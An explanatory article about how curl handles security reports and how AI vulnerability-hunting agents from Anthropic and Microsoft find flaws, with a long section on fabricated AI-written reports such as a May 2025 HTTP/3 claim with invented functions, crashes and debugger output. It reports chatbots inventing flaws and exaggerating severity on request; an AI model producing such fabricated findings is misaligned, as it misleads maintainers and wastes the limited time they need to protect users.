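# AI vulnerability-hunting agents and the people who must review what they report

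## How a software flaw is reported, judged and fixed

An AI vulnerability-hunting agent is a program, built around an AI model, that searches source code for security flaws and reports them. The reports usually go to the software's maintainers, who must check whether each claim is true and fix the code if it is. Maintainers decide what goes into an open-source project (one whose source code anyone may read and reuse) and handle incoming reports, often as volunteers. The procedure they follow took its basic form about twenty-five years ago and was developed around human researchers. Agents now submit their reports through the same procedure.

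That procedure is easy to observe in the curl project, which publishes every security report it receives, valid or not, by the time the case is closed. curl is a command-line tool and a library, libcurl, that other programs build in. Both transfer data to and from internet addresses. Phones, cars, televisions, game consoles and servers run it.

### Bug or vulnerability

A bug is any mistake that makes software misbehave, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote code in February 2020 that illustrates the difference, and he analyzed it in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023). curl can route traffic through an intermediary server, called a proxy, and SOCKS5, one of the protocols for doing so, allows host names of at most 255 bytes. If a name was longer, curl was supposed to look up the address itself instead of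 passing the name to the proxy. But the variable that recorded this choice reverted to its old value if the proxy was slow to answer, and curl then copied the whole name into a block of memory that might be too small to hold it.

This flaw was a vulnerability rather than an ordinary bug because an attacker could use it to do more than make a connection fail. A hostile web server could redirect a program that used libcurl to a host name more than 16,000 characters long. The excess would spill into neighbouring memory, which could crash the program or help an attacker take it over. As the project explained in its public advisory, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023), the command-line tool by default set aside 102,400 bytes, more than the longest name curl accepts, so the overflow could not happen there unless the user had capped the transfer speed. Programs that kept the library's default of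 16 kilobytes could overflow.

The official definition leaves the same room for judgement. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps the worldwide catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describe a vulnerability partly as something that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Whether a flaw qualifies therefore depends heavily on what the project has promised. The curl project has put much of this in writing, listing nearly twenty kinds of problem that it normally refuses to treat as vulnerabilities. If a malicious server can only make curl crash, the team will probably call that a bug, because such a server can cause similar trouble just by stalling, and applications have to survive crashes anyway. The developers of a web server, whose users need it to stay reachable, might well judge the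 same kind of crash a serious vulnerability.

Someone can read code correctly and still misjudge the risk a flaw poses. In December 2025 curl fixed a flaw in the function that compares a site's name with its security certificate. An attack required the user to use a host name that began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not permit, and the attacker to run an impostor site with a matching certificate. Stenberg describes the case in a series of 2026 blog posts that includes *Scrutinize our assessments*. Although the function plainly returned a wrong result in a security check, the team rated the risk "lower than LOW" and issued no CVE record, over the reporter's objections. The team based its decision on how people use curl, which cannot be learned from the source code.

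### From private report to release

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. It was published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers deal with one another. Discovery can take longer than all the other phases together. Stenberg's SOCKS5 mistake sat in the code for 1,315 days, and the project's automatic code analysers missed it despite repeated runs. Jay Satiro then noticed it and reported it on 30 September 2023.

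In 2025, as in Satiro's case, reports to curl arrived through HackerOne, a commercial platform that hosts private vulnerability reports and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. Only the reporter and curl's security team could read a report while the team worked on it, because a public report would have revealed the flaw to attackers before users had a fix. In a companion post to *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg announced that from 26 October 2026 the project would keep only flaws of high or critical severity private, and that reporters should submit less severe ones openly on GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code.

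The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the report is real, new and a vulnerability, how severe it is and who should fix it. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how curl does this. On average, someone on the team replied within the first hour. Assessment took from hours to several days and usually occupied several team members, who questioned the reporter and ran the reproducer, a script or input that triggers the claimed flaw on the receiver's machine. Most reports failed at this point. Some described plain bugs, which the team moved to the public bug tracker, and only a small fraction described vulnerabilities. In *The life of a curl security bug* (2017), by contrast, Stenberg wrote that the team ended up treating most of the reported issues as security problems. Neither post gives a rate, and in 2017 the team deliberately erred on the side of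 caution, so stricter judging may account for part of the change.

When a report is valid, the curl team and the reporter agree on a severity of low, medium, high or critical. Over about five years, only two of some eighty confirmed vulnerabilities were rated above medium. curl does not use CVSS, the numerical scoring system common elsewhere, because its maintainers think the scores leave out too much of what matters. Other organisations still assign CVSS scores to curl's flaws.

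The reporter often helps write the fix, and Satiro wrote the whole patch. In 2025 the curl team put fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws straight into the public code without mentioning security, but held back fixes for more serious flaws until about 48 hours before the release. That window allows better testing, because curl's test machinery works only on public code, while limiting the time an alert attacker has before the release to work out the flaw from the fix.

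Meanwhile the team writes an advisory describing the flaw, the conditions that trigger it and the affected versions. The team also reserves an identifier for the CVE record, the flaw's entry in the worldwide catalogue. curl can assign identifiers itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to do so for its own area. The CNA closest to a product has the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If no affected supplier is a CNA, CERT/CC can assign identifiers for the cases it coordinates. If a supplier will not request an identifier or cannot be reached, the finder can apply to MITRE, the American non-profit that is the programme's secretariat and assigner of last resort.

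Linux distributions such as Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu also have to hear about a flaw before the public does. They assemble many separate projects into complete operating systems, and many users get curl from them rather than from the curl project. Distributions often ship older versions of curl, and their staff normally have to adapt each fix to those versions. About a week before a release, curl therefore sends the fix to a private mailing list of distribution security staff. The rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allow an issue to stay secret on that list for at most 14 days, and the organisers prefer fewer than 7. Members may tell only colleagues who need to know. In 2017 at least one large commercial vendor regularly complained to Stenberg that two weeks was too short.

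curl normally releases every eight weeks, so a finished fix waits at most 56 days. For Satiro's report the team cut the cycle to 28 days. It told the distributions on 3 October, and Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38545 curl* (2023), the company's own tracking record, dates from the same day. On 11 October, eleven days after the report, curl published the fixed version together with the advisory. Debian's update came out that day too, as Muehlenhoff announced in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5523-1] curl security update* (2023).

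Installation is the last step, and curl's developers do not control it. Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-42915* (2024) reproduces a catalogue entry of 23 January 2024 that lists the versions of macOS and iOS in which Apple moved to the repaired curl. The entry is dated more than three months after the repaired curl was released, but Apple may have released some of the updates earlier, and its users then had to install them.

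Satiro received $4,660, at the time the largest bounty for a curl flaw, and the project received $1,165. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund that set payments by severity and in this case split them four to one between finder and project. Curl had no money for bounties in 2017, and it has again offered none since the end of January 2026. While the bounty ran, it paid only for confirmed vulnerabilities, so neither the finder nor the project received anything for a report that the team rejected, even after two days of work.

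### Coordinators

Satiro knew whom to tell and got a quick answer. Finders who cannot reach the software's maker, or whose flaw affects many companies' products, can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC first analyses the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it tries to contact the maker, sets a publication date, helps to develop and test a patch where necessary, and notifies companies that build the software into their own products. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert those companies and then publishes. It may decline a valid report because the severity is low or its staff are short of time, so reports sent to a coordinator also compete for limited staff time.

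### Why 90 days

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The period of secrecy in between is called the embargo. In the rival doctrine, full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once so that users can protect themselves and the maintainer is under pressure to act. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) complained of vendors who used secrecy without a time limit to put off repairs indefinitely, "sometimes for years", while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. Google suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software.

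Disclosure deadlines were already a ten-year-old idea by then. In a message to a security mailing list, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit would not make it work faster, but that frustrated finders tend to publish on their own when there is no orderly route to publication.

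Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, did most to establish the 90-day figure. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, so a long wait was dangerous even if nobody leaked anything. The team chose 90 days as an ambitious but achievable limit. Google (2015) extended the limit to the whole company and invited other researchers to copy the policy word for word. It called 90 days "middle-of-the-road", between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme then at HP. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that the Zero Day Initiative had reduced its limit from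 180 days, and that Microsoft objected that faster is not always better.

Vendors mostly met the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day rule and disclosed 95 of them without a patch, so it calculated that vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. That figure includes fixes made during a 14-day grace period, which Google introduced in February 2015 for fixes that were nearly ready. Of the 1,927 cases since then, vendors fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within 90 days. These rates are high, but Google gives no comparable count from before the deadline, only its recollection that fixes were slow. Project Zero's reports also came from a small group of experts whom vendors had good reason to take seriously.

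Project Zero now waits 30 days after a timely fix before it publishes the details, so that users have time to install the fix. It allows only 7 days to fix flaws that attackers are already using. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also discloses, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that the report exists and which product it concerns.

A 90-day limit in theory gives curl ample time to release a fix, since its next release is never more than 56 days away. But the 90 days start when the report arrives, and the release schedule helps only once somebody has read and understood the report.

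### Seven reviewers

In September 2025, curl's security team consisted of seven long-standing maintainers, including Stenberg. Together they answered reporters, judged claims, worked on fixes and wrote advisories. Slides by Stenberg (2026) list the same seven names and give an estimate of thirty billion curl installations, which is more than four billion per reviewer. Nobody can count the installations exactly, and Stenberg put the number at "over twenty billion" in a May 2026 post.

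Those installations make a mistake in either direction more serious. If the team dismisses a real vulnerability, billions of devices may stay open to attack. If it issues a CVE record for a flaw that could never hurt anyone, security staff all over the world start checking and patching for no benefit. Stenberg thinks a project has a duty to consider that wasted work, even though other people do it.

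The team's seven members face what *Scrutinize our assessments* and its companion posts call a "potentially almost unlimited amount of security researchers". Anyone with a HackerOne or GitHub account can send a report, but a new reviewer needs long experience of curl's code and the trust of the other members, who will share unrepaired flaws with them. Most reports come from first-time reporters, so the team usually has to judge each claim on its content rather than the reporter's reputation. In its first six years or so on HackerOne, curl received almost 600 reports, fewer than two a week. By September 2025 three or four were arriving every week, and each could still occupy several team members for days.

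## How AI agents search for flaws and produce reports

An AI model on its own only turns text into text. To search a program for vulnerabilities, it needs the source code, tools for running the program and a sequence of tasks. Developers call the software that supplies these a harness. A harness produces findings, which are suspected flaws that nobody outside has judged yet. A finding becomes a report when somebody sends it to the project.

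Harnesses vary widely in complexity. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple one from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It gives a general-purpose coding agent a single paragraph of instructions. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a far more elaborate system, code-named MDASH, that divides the work among more than 100 specialised agents running on several models.

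### From source code to report

The first step is to decide where to look. Anthropic's harness puts the project and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access. Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that interprets data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. The harness then starts a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated files. MDASH begins by indexing the code and studying its past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.

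Next, an agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about how it might fail. Anthropic's agents choose their own approach. Microsoft built its "auditor" agents from past vulnerabilities and their patches, and each one looks for a particular category of weakness. One flaw they found was in the Windows service that negotiates keys for encrypted connections, where two parts of the program each released the same block of memory. The relevant code spans six files, so the mistake can't be seen by reading any one of them. The strongest clue was that the programmers had handled the same operation correctly elsewhere in the code.

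The agent then tests the hypothesis. Anthropic's agent runs the program, adds debugging code if needed, and repeats the process until it has confirmed or rejected the suspected flaw. To detect memory errors, it can use AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it accesses memory it should not. MDASH first passes each finding to a second group of agents, called debaters, which argue for and against the claim that an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. If a debater running on a different model cannot refute the finding, the system treats it as more credible. If the type of flaw allows it, another group of agents then builds an input that triggers the flaw. Some of this work requires specialist knowledge that general models lack. For example, Microsoft's engineers wrote a plug-in that can construct log files to test findings in a Windows component that handles such files.

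When many agents search the same code, they often find the same flaw. Anthropic reduces repetition by assigning agents to different files, and MDASH merges equivalent findings before it tries to prove them. Some duplicates still get through. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the company's published totals fell in November partly because many findings it had reported to maintainers turned out to duplicate its other findings.

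The harness also has to assess how much a flaw matters. Anthropic gives each draft report to a fresh agent and asks whether the bug is "real and interesting". This step filters out valid findings that would affect almost nobody. But an agent works mainly from the code, and severity also depends on how people use the software. So Anthropic records up to three severity ratings for a finding, from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer.

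Finally, the model writes the report. Claude Security is a code scanner that Anthropic sells to companies. According to Anthropic's help page, each finding has a title, severity, category and location, followed by the evidence, an explanation of how an attack would work and advice on a fix. Language models write such text easily, and often at great length. Stenberg complains of enormous reports that explain every detail three times. He asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, in a few sentences, because anyone who cannot do that does not yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

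### What the systems have found

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran an early public test of such systems, the $29.5 million AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, teams' autonomous systems had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source projects, including curl. Stenberg examined the curl flaws in a post on the same blog as *Scrutinize our assessments* and thought them rather straightforward. Three were in code for protocols that the organisers had invented for the contest. He suspected that picking the planted flaws out from all the other issues the tools reported, real and imagined, was harder than finding them. All seven finalists published their systems, according to a Microsoft interview with Taesoo Kim, a member of the winning team. Kim and several teammates then joined Microsoft, where their work went into MDASH.

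Microsoft announced MDASH on 12 May 2026, along with 16 vulnerabilities that its engineers had used it to find in Windows networking and authentication code. Microsoft rated four of them critical. The company had also tested MDASH on a private practice driver containing 21 planted flaws. It found all 21 and produced no false positives (findings that turn out to be wrong). On old versions of two Windows components, it found 27 of 28 previously confirmed vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other. The results for these two components don't show how many false positives it produced.

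MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. That was the highest published score at the time. However, the benchmark supplies a description of each flaw, so it mainly measures whether a system can reproduce a known flaw, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

The most recent results come from the Linux kernel, which Microsoft does not control. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) covers reports that a Microsoft team made with MDASH's help. By 11 November, the 59 reports had led to 33 CVE records and 38 fixes accepted into the kernel. Because outside maintainers decided which fixes to accept, these figures are better evidence of usefulness than results from a test Microsoft designed itself.

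The number of flaws in Anthropic's published results grew quickly over the same year. By February 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and initially limited access to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. About 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

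Carlini and colleagues also give costs. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old vulnerability that human reviewers and automated tests had missed.

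Microsoft and Anthropic credit different parts of their systems for their results. Microsoft argues that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input", and notes that it achieved its CyberGym score with models anyone could use. Anthropic kept its simple harness from earlier projects and credits the improvement to the model. One of its standard tests makes a single attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Its previous models caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest classes, and Mythos Preview caused 595. The two companies used different models on different code, so their results don't show whether the harness or the model matters more. A fair comparison would run both harnesses with the same model on the same programs.

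curl's maintainers have judged the output of several systems. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, scans with AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. Stenberg estimates that a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities, or very roughly one for every twenty fixes. ZeroPath alone had produced more than 600 potential issues.

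An outside user then scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code with Mythos. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of them, rating it low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", though he acknowledged that the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs.

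The Mythos scan in May found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one that the curl team rated high severity and Stenberg called one of the worst in a long time. Tong had used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's newer scanning service, and the report included a complete environment for reproducing the problem. The curl team confirmed it within hours. The faulty code may have been added after the May scan. If it was not, the scan missed it, possibly because it used a different model or harness, or by chance. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the security company Tenable, reports that the number and severity ranking of findings varied by as much as 30% between runs in more than 500 hours of testing. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, and scanning the same code again can produce new findings.

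### What AI adds to older analysers

Projects like curl used automated tools long before language models. Static analysers search source code for suspicious patterns without running it, and fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. curl runs both continually. Even so, the analysers did not detect the SOCKS5 flaw.

Stenberg considers AI analysers significantly better than any of these older tools at finding security flaws. He says they can detect when code does something other than what the comment beside it describes. Conventional analysers generally disregard comments, even though a comment is often the only record of what the programmer intended. He also says AI models contain a good deal of information about the protocols curl implements and the outside libraries it uses, so they can flag code that is consistent with the rest of curl but breaks a protocol's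 rules, or that relies on a library for something the library does not do.

AI agents can also read code that the maintainers cannot build, because a language model needs only the text. curl runs on more than 110 operating systems and 28 processor types, and it contains code for platforms and configurations on which the project cannot run its usual analysers. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) added in October that the tools now build reproducers and write test cases. They also explain flaws clearly and often suggest patches, though the patches usually need more work.

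Older tools still have the advantage of being cheap and giving the same answer every time, so a project can run them automatically on each change. Stenberg also considers AI tools still weak at understanding security context. An agent may correctly find that curl behaves oddly but not recognise that the documentation warns users about that behaviour. Three of the four reported vulnerabilities that curl's team rejected from the Mythos scan were of this kind.

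By May 2026, Stenberg had seen AI tools report more examples of familiar mistakes in curl, but no new kind of vulnerability. A project's list of past vulnerabilities is therefore a useful guide to where others might be, and the Mythos scan used curl's list this way. Stenberg reports that whenever curl publishes a group of vulnerabilities and fixes, many researchers immediately use their AI tools to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes, so one fix can lead to reports of several other flaws.

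### Three kinds of sender

Maintainers receive AI-written reports from people who have done very different amounts of work. At one extreme, a person asks a chatbot whether some code is vulnerable and pastes the answer into a report. No harness has run the program, and the sender may not have checked that the function named in the report exists. Stenberg's October slides include a report in which the function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented.

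Other reports come from professional or amateur researchers who run a harness on a project they have chosen. They no longer have to build the harness themselves, because Anthropic's *Claude Security* is also available as a plug-in, with 8,580 recorded installations. It maps a program's structure, assigns agents to search the code, checks what they find and writes up the results with steps for reproducing them. It works on any repository the user can copy, which includes almost every open-source project. The user does not need to be an expert. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set Mythos Preview to work overnight, and it had found a serious, demonstrable flaw by morning. Such a researcher can send a well-tested report while knowing little about what the project promises its users.

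The third kind of sender is an organisation that scans hundreds of projects. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, scanned 230 of its repositories in three days in August 2026 and began passing the results to the projects responsible, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. Anthropic had reported findings to 680 projects by November. Organisations of this size can afford to have experts check findings before sending them, and Anthropic pays outside firms to check some of its findings.

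OSS Scanner sends its models' reports directly to open-source projects that opt in, before any human has reviewed them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced the service on 8 October. Established projects that matter to many users' security can sign up for free, regular scans. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot.

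curl's security team cares little how a reporter found a flaw. It wants to know whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. But the sender's method largely determines how much checking is left for the team.

### Who pays for the search and who pays for the reading

A human researcher can examine only so much code in a week, but agents are limited mostly by money. A sender with a larger computing budget can cover more files, repeat the search or try another model. US government agencies that use MDASH have had to choose which software to examine first because they have more code than they can scan, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Microsoft expects a new model to cut the cost of each scan by about half, which it suggests could let agencies cover more of their code on the same budget. Cheaper scans are therefore likely to produce more findings.

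A cheap scan can still produce findings that are expensive to review. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. The company estimated that reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. That is 1,780 hours of work, or most of a year for one full-time engineer. The estimate may be too high, since Contrast Security sells security products and a real team might dismiss many findings in less than half an hour. But curl's team usually needs much longer, and Stenberg says that better reports take more time than poor ones.

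A sender can do more of the checking by testing findings before reporting them. The Contrast Security scan cost about nine cents per finding, while Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD, in which agents tested suspected flaws, cost hundreds of dollars per finding. The comparison is rough because the two searches covered different programs and may have counted findings differently, but it suggests that the cheapest way to produce findings leaves most of the checking to the recipient.

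Microsoft pays both for scans of Windows and for the engineers who deal with the results, so it has a direct financial reason to limit false positives. *Defense at AI speed* says that every finding at Microsoft has an owner and that noise from a tool is "everyone's problem". A stranger who scans curl has much less reason to limit false positives, because curl's maintainers read the reports and the stranger pays nothing for their time.

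Even a company that pays for review can fall behind its own agents. In early October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, counting every distinct possible flaw its models had recorded, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November there were 37,966 candidates and outside firms had reviewed 6,376.

Any one program may eventually have fewer flaws left to find. Stenberg has found that bugs in curl become harder to find as the team fixes the old ones, and that newly found vulnerabilities tend to be less serious. He expects reports to slow down at some point, but in October 2026 he still expected their number to rise.

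## Reports of flaws that do not exist

On 4 May 2025, the curl project received the wholly fabricated report that appears in Stenberg's October 2026 slides. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), the HackerOne user evilginx described an attack through HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. HTTP/3 sends many streams of data over one connection. evilginx claimed that a hostile server could corrupt curl's memory by making streams 3 and 7 depend on each other, and that an attacker might use this to run code on the user's machine.

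### Anatomy of a fabricated report

evilginx supplied nearly everything a reviewer could want, including a modified web server, a script to launch the attack, a debugging session and a rule for detecting the attack on a network. The debugging session mattered most, because it seemed to prove that curl had crashed. A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect its memory. evilginx's instructions were to set a pause at a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, run curl and watch it crash there. One of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, would then contain `0x4141414141414141`.

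Stenberg later made the report one of his favourite examples and presented it in February 2026 at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels. In his slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), he lists the register contents as invented, along with the function, the debugging session and the crash.

The invented details are convincing because they resemble real ones. A function with the prefix ngtcp2 is plausible because curl can use a library of that name for HTTP/3. The number 41 is the code for the letter A, and researchers often fill their test data with As so they can recognise it if it ends up in the wrong place. The server in the report sends 65,535 As at a time, so a register full of 41s looks like a textbook memory overflow.

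Other details suggest that nobody ran the attack. evilginx labelled the crash "Expected Output". According to a comment in the server's code, it opens 100 streams, but the loop below the comment opens only 50. The final step sends the words "TRIGGER_MEMORY_CORRUPTION", which are ordinary data. A reviewer could not reject the report on these grounds alone, though, because people who have found real flaws also write careless reports.

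### Why a language model writes such text

A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, and it has learned from many real security advisories and crash logs. Without curl's source code or a way to run the program, it can still write text that looks like a vulnerability report, but it has nothing to check the details against. Debugger output is especially easy to imitate because the message for this kind of crash hardly changes except for an address and a function name. An agent with a working debugger would have discovered that the function was missing as soon as it tried to set a breakpoint there. evilginx did not say which tool produced the report or what access it had.

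Asking a chatbot to find a security problem can make it more likely to invent one, because the request implies that a problem exists. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of the FOSDEM talk for the news site LWN, reports Stenberg's view that many senders sincerely believe a chatbot will find a flaw if they ask for one. The chatbot will also make the problem sound horrible if they ask it to.

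Models can also combine true facts into a false claim. In October 2023, the day before curl published Satiro's SOCKS5 flaw, a user reported that the secret code changes for it had leaked onto the internet. Stenberg's January 2024 post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* explains that the public changes were for older flaws and that curl had released them on purpose. The user said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and knowing this helped the team close the report quickly.

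### Why it takes an expert to refute one

A more convincing report, of a memory overflow in curl's code for the WebSocket protocol, arrived on 28 December 2023. It was written in proper English and proposed a fix, and the sender had a decent record on HackerOne. Within nineteen minutes of acknowledging it, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, received several more hallucinated answers and closed the report that afternoon.

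Refuting a false report is harder than confirming a real flaw, which a reviewer can do by triggering it once. A reviewer who cannot find the flaw may have missed it, as everyone missed the SOCKS5 mistake for years. A failed reproducer is also inconclusive. To test the HTTP/3 claim, for example, reviewers would first have had to modify another project's server, and a mistake in that setup could have made the test fail.

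Even confirming that the function does not exist takes some knowledge. Its name begins with ngtcp2, so a reviewer who did not find it in curl would also have to search the ngtcp2 library, perhaps in several versions. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that he had wasted "far too much time" on the report, partly because he was still new to such reports.

### From early complaints to seven reports in sixteen hours

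Before chatbots existed, people hoping for a bounty already sent curl worthless reports. They searched its code for suspicious patterns and submitted whatever matched, but Stenberg could discard these reports quickly. By January 2024 the bounty had brought in 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 of them, or 15%, as vulnerabilities, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% described neither. Stenberg worried that AI made bad reports look better, so each took longer to dismiss.

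Maintainers of other projects soon had similar complaints. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation helps triage reports for several projects, including the standard version of Python. In *Slop security reports for open source*, Larson (2024) attributed the trend to language models, faulty scanner results and uncritical reporters. Maintainers came to use "AI slop" for plausible AI-written reports with no real content. Larson thought maintainers should treat such reports as if they were malicious, according to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*.

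Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer who posts as gregkh, at one point counted about one hallucinated report a week sent to the kernel's security team. He considered that "not bad" compared with other projects. He also mentioned a real security bug that someone had found with an AI tool. The people who reported it had first checked that it was real, and they included a patch.

curl had seen nothing so useful. On 6 May 2025, two days after the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he added that curl had not yet received a single valid security report made with AI's help.

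Stenberg reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by early July, only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. At the average of two submissions a week, that is two or three vulnerabilities, so one more would have changed the rate noticeably. The rate was still low the following February, when Stenberg estimated at FOSDEM that it had fallen from one report in six to one in 20 or 30 (3% to 5%).

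The reports that the team recognised as AI slop cannot explain the whole decline. In July 2025 they made up about 20% of submissions. Without them, the confirmation rate would have been about 6%, still far below 15%. Stenberg had also noticed more "human slop", his term for reports that were equally worthless but not obviously written by AI. He often suspected that AI had produced these too.

Reports came in even faster in January 2026. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week*, his mail of 16 January, that seven had arrived within sixteen hours. Several described real bugs, and the team spent a good while on them, but none described a vulnerability. The team had received twenty submissions in the first sixteen days of the year, more than four times the rate of early 2025, and was already preparing to end the bounty.

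### What refutation costs

At a confirmation rate of 5%, the team reads 19 invalid reports for every valid one. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four people perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes up to three hours each. The table shows the total hours three readers would spend on invalid reports for each vulnerability they confirm.

| Confirmation rate | Invalid reports per valid one | Hours at 30 minutes per reader | Hours at 3 hours per reader |
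|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 8.5 | 51 |
| 5% | 19 | 28.5 | 171 |
| 3.3% (one in 30) | 29 | 43.5 | 261 |

The last column is an upper limit, because only some reports took three hours. Not all of this time was wasted, since some of the invalid reports led to fixes for ordinary bugs. But the fall from 15% to 5% more than triples the reviewing time per confirmed vulnerability even if every report takes as long to read as before, and in Stenberg's experience the new ones took longer.

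The burden is heaviest for part-time maintainers. Stenberg works on curl full-time, but he wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project. The team received eight worthless reports in one week of July 2025. If three people read each report and the seven team members shared the work equally, each member would have spent about 1.7 hours on them at half an hour per reading, or more than ten hours at three hours per reading.

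### Effects on reviewers and reporters

curl puts security reports ahead of all other work, so a false one delays fixes for bugs that do affect users. In his FOSDEM slides, Stenberg also mentions harm to maintainers' sleep and mental health. His October 2026 slides describe the burnout that comes from saying "This isn't real" many times a day.

The many false reports also make it harder for honest newcomers to win a maintainer's trust. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable, but the user can then open a new account, so curl's team can learn very little from an unfamiliar name. Under the May 2025 rules, anyone who admitted to using AI could expect a series of questions testing whether they understood their own report.

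Stenberg also ridiculed some senders in public. In January 2026, one of them told him that he had ruined their professional life. He thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the sender only by an alias, but the conversation reminded him that many senders are ordinary people misled by an AI. He wrote that this sender might be a teenager who had made a single mistake. He still defended mocking people who report flaws they do not understand and cannot reproduce.

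For curl's users, the greater danger is that a tired reviewer dismisses a true report. If 5% of reports are confirmed, someone who rejected every report unread would be right 19 times out of 20, so reviewers learn to expect no real flaw. Stenberg says the flood of reports creates a risk that real ones will be rejected, but he gives no example of this at curl.

### Recognising AI-written reports

Maintainers could set aside AI-written reports, or read them last, if they could reliably identify them. Stenberg looks for signs of AI writing such as excessive politeness, flawless English, titles with every word capitalised, emoji, many bullet points and great length. When he asks a follow-up question, the reply often apologises at length and then goes off topic.

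These signs show at most that an AI helped with the writing. Stenberg noted in January 2024 that people who are not fluent in English may use AI to translate or polish a report about a real flaw, and he sees nothing wrong with that. Length is not a reliable sign either. Larson, in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, notes that overly thorough humans also send reports as long as a blog post, and that the length takes up maintainers' time whether or not the flaw is real.

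Asking reporters whether they had used AI worked only briefly. According to Brockmeier, three or four admitted it before people stopped doing so. Without honest answers, the team cannot check its guesses or work out how often they are wrong. In his February slides, Stenberg put slop at 30% to 70% of submissions and called the exact rate "hard to assess".

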